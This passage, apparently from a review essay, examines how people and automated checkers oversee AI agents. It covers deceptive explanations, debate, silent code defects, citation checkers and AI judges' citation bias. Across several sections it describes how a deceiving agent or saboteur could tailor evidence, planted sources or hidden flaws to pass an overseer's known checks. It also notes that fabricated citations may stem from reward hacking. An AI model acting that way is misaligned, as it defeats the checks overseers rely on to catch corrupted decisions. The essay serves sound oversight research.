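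The results of Irons and colleagues fit this account only if "easy to check" means more than "easy to read". Participants got through the AI explanations fastest but caught the fewest errors with them. An explanation that says a study took place in Alberta takes seconds to read, but nobody can tell whether that is true without the article. The passages took a little longer to read, but one that placed the study in Scotland would immediately show the error. This distinction also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that links improved people's judgement, while explanations mostly made them agree with the AI.

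Palod and colleagues provide a weaker test, because they chose problems that most participants could not verify. The account predicts that explanations of any kind will do little to expose errors in such problems, and every group rejected close to half of the wrong answers, about what they would have achieved by guessing. The account also predicts that a trace should be most useful to people who can follow the steps but would need a long time to find them. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time, the trace group judged 61.7% of answers correctly, compared with 47.4% for the group that saw only the answer. But the trace group's advantage was nearly as large among participants who said they could not solve the problem at all (58.9% compared with 46.7%). The account can explain this only if these participants were better at judging the steps than they thought.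 These subgroups are small, so chance may also have played a part.

A person who can't verify an answer may still be right to accept it. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They say that if she follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, she still made a sensible choice. This defence is much weaker when someone may be tampering with the AI's sources, because an agent's accuracy on ordinary purchases is weak evidence of its accuracy on a purchase for which somebody has planted a survey.

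### Checking one supplier and checking the best of three

Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples resembles the manager's problem. A maze has three exits, and the AI has to say which one is nearest to the entrance. It names an exit and draws the route. A person can confirm that the route is valid, but not that it is shorter than the routes to the other two exits. Fok and Weld did not run the experiment, but they expect that this explanation would not help and that one showing the shortest route to each exit would.

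If an agent recommends supplier B and explains only B's merits, the manager can confirm B's safety certificate and price and still not know whether A would have been better. With a table giving the same facts about all three suppliers, and a link and the relevant source sentence for each fact, she could compare them herself. If the cell for A's delivery record were empty, she would know the agent hadn't found it. Reading the table would take longer than reading a paragraph praising B, but much less time than researching three suppliers.

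The quoted sentences would also have to come from sources the manager has reason to trust. Fok and Weld count a quotation as a way to verify a simple fact, such as where Einstein was born, only when it comes from a trusted source. A quotation from the planted survey would make the 97% easier to find but wouldn't help her learn whether it is true, so she may well stop once she has found it.

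## Whether people notice misleading explanations and hidden defects

In most of the experiments on explanations, the AI's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes or imitations of them, and nobody had chosen the evidence to persuade a particular reader. But someone who wants the purchasing manager to order from supplier B can choose evidence to persuade that manager.

Honest errors often leave signs. An agent that confuses two suppliers may cite a page that attributes the 97% to supplier A, or it may contradict itself, as some of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. A deceiver can reread the report, delete the contradiction and find a better source. A deceiver who knows which checks the manager runs can also make sure the report passes them. People therefore probably detect honest errors more often than competent deception.

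### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the answers were right. The other 30 were wrong and came with persuasive explanations. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating. The last row of this table is calculated from the paper's other figures:

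| Reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation (65% of ratings) | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge (21%) | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI (13%) | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 |

Over all ratings, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants did distinguish between them, though poorly. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.2 if the ratings were decisions. Fan and colleagues conclude from the first row that people who rely on an explanation can't detect that the answer is wrong, but that row leaves out many of the people most likely to notice. A participant who knew the right answer would probably give her own knowledge as the reason, which puts her low rating in the second row.

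Participants gave ratings rather than making decisions, and a rating of 4.5, just above the middle of the scale, doesn't show whether the person would have approved an order. They also had little chance to check anything, because the survey warned them whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. The results therefore describe how people judge an explanation only by reading it, as the manager would if she didn't open the links.

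Trust depended heavily on the subject:

| Field | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In business, the field closest to the manager's, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. They also did so on hard questions (4.73 for wrong answers, 4.53 for right ones), but on easy questions they trusted wrong answers much less (3.69 for wrong answers, 4.98 for right ones). Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to explanations when they can't verify the answer. That would explain equal trust in right and wrong answers, but not greater trust in wrong ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether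 the right answers came with equally persuasive explanations. If the explanations for right answers were plainer, style could explain why participants trusted wrong answers more.

Citations and statistics were the most consistently trusted kind of evidence, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that citations raise trust. One example from the study shows how a citation can raise trust without supporting the answer. The AI answered that the epiglottis moves upward to keep food out of the airway during swallowing, and its explanation cited a well-known physiology textbook. The epiglottis actually folds down over the airway. The textbook is real, and a reader who recognized the title would have had more reason to believe the answer unless she looked up the passage.

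### Deceptive explanations and belief

A change in belief is closer to a decision than a trust rating is. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw a short explanation.

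| | Belief in false headlines that the AI called true | Belief in true headlines that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The figures for true headlines may be too large. The researchers' statistical model includes terms for how much an effect differs between true and false headlines. If the paper reports those terms instead of the full effects, the actual drops are 1.01 and 0.40 points. Either way, a deceptive explanation added 40% to 45% to the effect of the wrong verdict.

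Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the deceptive ones moved people's ratings 0.29 to 0.40 points further. They did not preregister this comparison, and it favours deception because someone who first rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation's logic was bad, meaning that its reasons would not have established the verdict even if they were true. The manager could catch this kind of flaw without opening a link, for instance if the agent argued that B delivers on time because its factory is new. The planted survey has no such flaw, because if B really delivered 97% of its orders on time, that would be a good reason to choose B.

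Danry and colleagues found that, after a deceptive explanation, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that people who relied on their own knowledge were the best at telling wrong answers from right ones. But Danry and colleagues asked about knowledge only after participants had rated the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

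Even researchers can misjudge which explanation is deceptive. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also covered trivia. Flight recorders are orange, but that version's table of examples lists the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive.

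GPT-3, a model several generations old, wrote the explanations in both versions. Newer models can probably write more convincing ones, so the effects could be larger today.

### Verified quotations, with one adviser or two

Software can guarantee that a quotation is genuine. A 2023 experiment shows how useful that guarantee is when the person choosing the quotations may be lying.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard two-choice questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The advisers, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the whole story and could quote short passages, which the interface highlighted to show that they were word for word. In some sessions, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In others, two advisers argued for opposite answers.

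| | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 96 | 154 |
| Judge chose the right answer | 74% | 84% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of the story quoted | 5.8% | 3.5% |

Judges with one adviser saw more verified text but made more mistakes than judges with two. Most of the mistakes came from dishonest advisers, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. If exactly half of the single advisers were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones. In the terms used for the manager, that would be a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 12%. With two advisers, the judge was wrong 16% of the time overall, so the opposing adviser helped mainly when a single adviser would have lied.

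A verified quotation shows what a text says, but not how someone chose the quotation. Suppose 20 customers have reviewed B, and an agent quotes three favourable reviews. If the agent had picked them at random, all three would be favourable 72% of the time if B were good, with 18 favourable reviews, and 2% of the time if B were bad, with six. The quotations would then be strong evidence for B. But an agent that wants B to win can find three favourable reviews in either case, so its quotations give the manager almost no evidence about B. An opponent who has read the same reviews can quote 14 complaints if B is bad, but only two if B is good.

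The judges' mistakes fit this account. In 52% of the wrong decisions with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. The judge had to guess what was missing and ask for it, whereas an opponent already knew the story and had a reason to point out the omission. Judges could also learn from an opponent's silence, because a claim that a well-informed opponent could not refute was more likely to be true.

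Adding an opposing adviser introduced other problems. In 46% of the wrong decisions with two advisers, the honest adviser did not use important evidence from the story. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either adviser could answer the other. These percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each arrangement. The experiment was also not fully randomized, because the researchers added the single-adviser sessions partway through and the participants changed over the months.

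Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in the advisers' role and found that adding an opponent didn't help (judges were right 78% of the time with two advisers and 80% with one). GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges with a single adviser did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Later models argue far better, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models in 2024, and Fan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such debates can help people spot a model's errors on tasks beyond their expertise.

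Two-sided explanations imitate this arrangement with fewer resources, but one model writes both sides, so it has no incentive to look for the most damaging evidence.

The manager could similarly have a second agent argue for supplier A. That agent could find complaints that the first one left out. But the advisers in the experiment were arguing about a genuine text, and both had the whole text. To challenge a planted survey, the second agent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as delivery records from B's customers.

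### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

An agent's work can also contain a flaw that the agent doesn't report. *Looks Fine to Me* measured how well people find such flaws. Each of the 36 participants supervised a coding agent on six short tasks for an imaginary gym. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

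They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%):

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable conflicts | Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment status | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
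| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed close to 4. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (one person on one task) where the defect remained. A company would have learned almost nothing about which code was faulty by asking its overseers how confident they were.

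In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often these extra checks could not have exposed the defect. They reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code. To find the billing defect by testing, a participant had to enter a charge and a refund of the same amount and see whether the balance came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge, though also sensible, would not have revealed the defect.

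The researchers followed each case through these steps:

- In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognized what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect.

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never ran a test that could have exposed the problem. In five others, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

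The manager can make the same mistake with a report. Asking the agent whether it is sure about B's delivery record is like asking it to check its own code. Asking for B's record on orders of 5,000 valves or more could expose a survey that covered only small orders. But she has to realize that the recommendation could fail because of order size before she can ask that, and a page of citations doesn't prompt her to consider it.

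More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, which the researchers could not rule out because they had no comparison group that didn't see its results.

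A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence of how fast vigilance fades. If the pattern is real, a manager whose agent is nearly always right may rarely see the failures that prompt more careful checking.

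Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so the gap doesn't mean that five more minutes would have led them to catch the defects they missed.

The defects that the researchers planted resemble honest slips more than sabotage. Like sabotage, though, they pass the check that the overseer is known to run. A saboteur could go further and choose a flaw that hardly anyone would think to test for, like the one in the timetable.

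### How developers say they review agents

Professional developers describe habits that would leave many silent defects in place. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in mid-2025. Most did not deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. They put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent and reviewing the finished code.

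Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in those final reviews. Each rests on an assumption that can fail:

| Shortcut | How a bad result could get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the agent's plan instead of its work | The agent departs from the plan, for example after reading hidden instructions |
| Taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct | No test covers the defect |
| Skimming summaries and outputs for anything odd | The summary leaves out the harmful step |
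| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The overseer can't recognize the error |

The second shortcut fails on every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me*. The fourth applies when overseers are least able to notice a problem. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents' answers can help catch random errors, but not errors caused by a planted page that misleads both agents.

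Some developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line because he had to answer for the code in meetings. Others relaxed their standards for prototypes, which is reasonable when a failure would do little harm. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, so they had less to monitor during a run than they would with an agent that works for hours.

These accounts are self-reported, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Still, the developers had little reason to make their reviews sound less careful than they were. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary for coping with the volume of code that agents produce, and they advise agent makers to make outputs easier to verify.

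### Citations and planted evidence in one experiment

To learn whether citations help the manager catch a corrupted decision, researchers would have to vary the citations, plant misleading evidence and count how many bad decisions people reject. None of these experiments does all three:

| Experiment | Varied citations or links | Misleading material | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Wrong answers, but honest pages behind the links | Chose an answer |
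| Fan and colleagues | Yes, as one kind of evidence | Persuasive explanations of wrong answers | Rated trust |
| Danry and colleagues | No | Deceptive explanations | Rated belief |
| Michael and colleagues | No, every adviser could quote | Selective quotation from an honest text | Chose an answer |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | No | Defects in an agent's code | Accepted or repaired the code |

Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Participants would judge an agent's supplier recommendations, some sound and some based on a planted page. Half the participants would get links they could open, and the other half would get the same text without links. The researchers could also include recommendations with honest errors, to see whether links help people catch these errors but not the planted pages.

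Testing whether links lower the detection rate would require more data on deception than most of the experiments in the table provide. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 50% to 40%, researchers would need about 385 judgements of corrupted recommendations in each group. If each participant judged four, that would take roughly 100 people per group, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

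## Automatic checkers and AI overseers

If the purchasing manager doesn't open the links, software can open them for her. With some computing time, a checker can go through every citation in every report, checking the fortieth link the same way as the first.

### What each step tests

Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, describe a tool that checks the citations in a scientific paper, typically in about 11 minutes. A checker for the agent's report on supplier B would follow much the same steps:

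| Step | What the software does | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | Searches a catalogue for the trade magazine's survey, or requests its link | The source exists |
| Fetch the page | Downloads the survey's text | The source exists |
| Find the passage | Picks out the lines about on-time delivery | The source supports the claim |
| Judge support | Has a language model compare those lines with the agent's sentence | The source supports the claim |
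| Flag the sentence | Marks it as supported, partly supported or unsupported | None, but it can make up for an overseer who doesn't look |

The steps don't test whether the agent relied on the survey, which would require running the agent again. They also don't test whether the survey is honest, so a planted survey would get a green mark. The three genuine pages in the hijacked agent's report would too. Detectors of hijacked agents check the logs rather than the citations.

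A checker can also miss sentences altogether. *GANDR* (2026) presents a system that splits legal answers into single claims and checks each one. Two people with legal training reviewed a sample of its verdicts, but they saw only the claims the software had split off, so their review could not reveal any claims it had missed.

### Tools that look for invented references

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 to be problematic, which included wrong titles and mismatched authors as well as works that nobody could find. The rates and d′ values below follow from their counts:

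| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% | 1.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% | 1.4 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% | 0.7 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% | −0.1 |

The best tools missed almost none of the problematic references, but they also flagged about half of the sound ones. If one reference in 100 were invented, RefChecker would flag all or nearly all of the 10 invented references in a set of 1,000, along with about 500 real ones. The sample is small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, so the tools' ranking could easily change in a larger test.

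Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to software that misreads reference lists in PDF files and to catalogues that have gaps and often incomplete records. HalluCiteChecker searches three collections that mostly cover computing and neighbouring fields, while Hallucinator searches more than nine. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences, which may explain some of its false alarms.

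These catalogues would be of little use to the manager, because they list scholarly works and her agent cites a trade magazine, a price list and a certifier's register. For web pages, the checker has to request the link, which is easier. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that does this, it cut broken links to below 1%. But a working link is weak evidence that the reference is right. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses 100 invented references that the company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Some of them carry a real paper's identifier under a false title, so the checker has to compare the title too.

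All 100 references in that test were fakes, so it measured a detection rate but no false alarm rate.

Checkers that search the web can get worse without anyone changing them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a language model with web search to decide whether references were real. Partway through the study, the model's searches became less reliable, and it began to label real works as fabricated because it could not confirm them. Naboulsi noticed during data collection and had a sample judged again, but a company that bought such a checker might only see a rise in alarms.

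### Tools that judge support

Mocan and colleagues tested the steps of their checker separately and then together:

| What they tested | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the full text | 992 references in 23 papers | 57.6% fetched |
| Finding the right passage | Abstracts | 98% found |
| Finding the right passage | Full papers | 68% found |
| Judging support, given the right passages | 100 claims | 73% correct |
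| Judging support, given passages the software found | The same 100 claims | 64% correct |
| The whole process | Eight papers | 71% of verdicts correct |

Fetching the cited papers was the largest obstacle. The tool obtained 86% of the references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where more papers require a subscription. More troublingly, users reported that the tool sometimes downloaded only the free first pages of a paper, found no support there and returned "not supported" instead of warning that it could not read the rest. A checker for an agent could avoid much of this if the agent's tool log kept the text of every page it retrieved.

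Most of the citations behind the 71% did support their claims, so the figure is a better measure of how often the tool approves sound citations than of how often it catches bad ones. One person supplied the correct verdicts, and in most disagreements the tool chose "partially supported" where that person chose "supported". Partial verdicts also make the scores hard to interpret. On one public dataset, the tool's accuracy was 72% if "partially supported" counted as support and 32% if it counted as not enough information.

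Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, looked more closely at why checkers go wrong. Their system checks what peer reviewers say about a paper against the paper itself. For one test they took 500 claims from the papers, so the right verdict was always "supported", and then inspected 150 of the errors that five models made:

- In 83 cases (55.3%), the model had the right passage but was too strict, for example because the passage did not repeat an exact count.
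- In 54 cases (36.0%), the software had not found the passage.
- In 13 cases (8.7%), the output was malformed.

By design, all 150 errors were false alarms, so they don't show why a checker would approve an unsupported claim. The same models did far worse on real reviewers' remarks. On 300 of these, models that read the whole paper chose the same label as the human annotators, out of four options, at most 38% of the time. Part of that gap may come from different evidence, since the human labels mostly matched labels based on the authors' replies to the reviewers, while the models saw only the paper. Many remarks also mixed fact with opinion, as a recommendation to buy from B does.

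Recent AI judges do better when they only have to compare a claim with a short text. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a test of quotations in medical answers, Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 pairs of claim and quotation. The AI judge agreed with them on 91% and 89% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 91%. Whenever the judge differed from a person, the judge was stricter, and both people confirmed all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts. But strictness varies between judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with two annotators on 90.2% and 95.0% of claims, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of the annotators had accepted.

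Older AI judges tended to be too lenient. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of the pairs. The assessors found no support in 35% of pairs and GPT-4o in only 18%. But the assessors also made mistakes, such as overlooking supporting sentences in the middle or at the end of a passage. Another person who re-examined a sample of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%.

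A strict checker protects the manager only if she can dismiss false alarms quickly. If it wrongly flags 10% of sound citations, about 27% of sound reports with three citations will contain a false alarm, so she can't reject every flagged report. But if the checker shows the cited passage next to the flagged sentence, she can settle most alarms in a few seconds, such as one raised because the survey gives 96.8% and the agent wrote 97%.

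### Whether citations sway AI judges

An AI overseer that decides whether to approve the whole report can, like the manager, take the presence of links as a sign of quality. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested AI judges for this kind of "authority bias" by citing plausible books that a model had invented, complete with author and page number.

The largest experiment of this kind is AuthorityBench, presented in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026). It was built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true. Each claim appeared with a real citation, a fabricated one or none, and the citation gave an author, a journal or other outlet, and a year. Seven models responded to the claims, though four of the models received only a sample of 15,000 prompts. A smaller model decided whether each response was factually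 wrong.

Fabricated citations led every model to make more errors on true claims:

| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Increase over no citation (points) | Effect of a fabricated citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | More errors |
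| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | No clear effect |

Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. Many of these citations were irrelevant to the claim, since half came from a different field. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia and had no scholarly references, so Khurana and colleagues used references from the other three fields. That may be why the models did worst on these claims, with error rates of up to 78% on true ones with fabricated citations. Legal claims were barely affected.

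Khurana and colleagues interpret the results as deference to authority, but this is hard to accept for true claims, because the citations supported them and a model that deferred would have made fewer errors. Suspicion of the citations better explains the results for Llama, GPT and Claude, which rejected more true claims and accepted fewer false ones when a dubious reference was attached. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose from 32.1% to 47.1% on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. The paper leaves unclear whether that fall is from the model's 17.0% error rate on false claims without citations. If it is, and if every error was a wrong acceptance or rejection, the model's d′, a measure of how well it distinguished true claims from false ones, fell from 1.42 to 1.33. The citations made it more likely to reject claims but no better at telling which were true. The two Gemma models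 and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, so their additional errors on false claims do look like deference.

Some of the errors may be scoring mistakes. If a model responded that the cited paper does not show what the sentence attributes to it, the small model that scored the answers may have counted this as denying a true claim.

The journal's reputation made no consistent difference. An invented article had about the same effect whether it was attributed to a leading journal or an obscure one, which suggests that the models reacted more to the form of a citation than to its content. They could judge little else, because they could not look anything up. An AI overseer that can open the survey is in a better position than the seven models in this experiment, several of which were small. Khurana and colleagues also cite Schuster and colleagues (2026), who found that models prefer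 information from institutions, but that less credible sources can reverse this preference by repeating a claim. Copying a planted survey to several websites may therefore be more effective than putting it on one impressive site.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied judges that choose between two answers. They used 12,249 pairs of cited answers to scientific questions, which researchers had already compared, and had four open-weight models judge the same pairs. Then they estimated how features of the citations related to the choice, holding the length and content of the answers constant. The figures give the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead on that feature grew by one standard deviation:

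| Judge | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | No clear effect |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

All four models favoured varied sources about three to four times as strongly as people did, although only the people could open the sources. The models did not simply reward long reference lists, and Skywork, the only one trained as a judge, strongly preferred shorter ones. The measure of variety counts distinct sources, so three copies of a planted survey would rate as more varied than three links to one page. These are correlations in existing answers, and better answers may draw on more sources for reasons the analysis did not capture.

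Naboulsi built a judge that rated citations only on surface features, with no information about whether the sources existed. In 86% of comparisons, it rated the output of models that had been further trained from text predictors into assistants higher. Those models also fabricated more citations, and the judge rated them higher because they cited more. The judge was deliberately oversimplified, and Naboulsi concludes that rewards in training may cause fabrication but that this has not been proven. An overseer that counts links without opening them would have the same weakness, which agents trained to satisfy it could learn to exploit.

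Overseers can't rely on an AI judge's written reasons to reveal what influenced its decision. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges favoured answers that researchers had labelled as recent or as written by an expert, but their explanations rarely mentioned the recency label. Other models' reasoning traces similarly leave out hints the models were given.

### Linking claims to the analysis behind them

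Many of an agent's statements are calculated from data, so there is no page to cite. For example, a chatbot might report that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandon their carts, and the only evidence is the code it ran. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of citation designed for this case. The agent analyses the data with fixed tools that record each step and its result in a table, and links each number in its answer to a cell of that table. A user who points at "31.3%" sees which visitors the agent selected, that 67.3% of them added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout, and that 31.3% is the difference between those two figures.

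In a second mode, an agent checks existing statements against the data. It marks correct figures in blue and wrong ones in red, and shows where a wrong figure conflicts with the calculation. Law and colleagues tested this with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Each rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong:

- Two misreported a correct result. One turned "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times higher".
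- Two rested on a missing step. One gave a figure for customers aged 45 to 70 that was really the figure for all ages.

A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the linked steps with the red marks:

| Average rating | Statements only | Code | Linked steps and red marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
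| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones as slightly more accurate than the correct ones. Two of the four hypotheses held in full. Code and links both raised ratings of correct statements, and links lowered ratings of wrong statements more than code did. The paper says the third hypothesis, that explanations would lower the chatbot's perceived reliability, partially held, which is generous because neither group with explanations differed significantly from the group without. The fourth held in part, because people with links understood the steps better than those with only statements but no better than those with code.

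The drop to −2.17 is large, but participants could have done very well by believing the colours and ignoring the steps, because the red marks flagged all four errors and none of the six correct statements. No group saw only the links or only the marks. The best evidence that the analysis itself helps comes from the code group, which had no marks and still rated wrong statements 1.6 points lower than people who saw only the statements. The experiment didn't include an error that the checker had marked in blue, which is the case that matters most for a corrupted decision. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have acted on a wrong figure.

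This kind of link would work well for claims about the manager's own records, such as how many of B's past deliveries to her company arrived late. If the agent took the delivery data from B's website instead, the figure could be false even if every step were correct.

### Green marks and the overseer's own checks

The manager may stop checking once the automatic checker shows a green mark. The best evidence on this comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for paid volunteers working alone. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the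 time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

Jain and colleagues then gave new groups different parts of the checker's output for those difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence without a verdict raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker's verdict was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that the output could mislead. A verdict alone, without reasoning or a confidence score, did no clear harm. *To Believe or Not To Believe* likewise found that retrieved passages were a better compromise than AI explanations.

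In the best arrangement, the checker decided the sentences on which it was confident, and people with the quoted evidence decided the other 15% by majority vote. Together they were right 91.3% of the time. However, in a later round, when the same pool of people had practised, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

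This division would not protect the manager against a planted survey. A checker that compares the sentence with the cited page would report high confidence that the survey supports the 97%, so the manager would never see the citation. The Google DeepMind checker searches more widely and might find a contradiction elsewhere, but few people write about B's deliveries.

Seeing a verdict first may also affect trained assessors. In a second part of the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The questions were different, so the label may not explain the whole rise. Some of the extra agreement may also have come from assessors avoiding mistakes they would have made without the label.

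Mocan and colleagues asked 11 experienced peer reviewers how they would use Ref Verifier's verdicts. Most agreed strongly that they would re-check a "not supported" verdict. It is unclear whether they would accept a "supported" verdict without checking, because the paper gives the median answer as 5 out of 7, which would be mild agreement, but equates it with 3, "Disagree". The paper calls the reviewers cautious, but 11 people's predictions about their own behavior would be weak evidence either way. If users re-check only "not supported" verdicts, they will correct the tool's false alarms but not its wrong "supported" verdicts.

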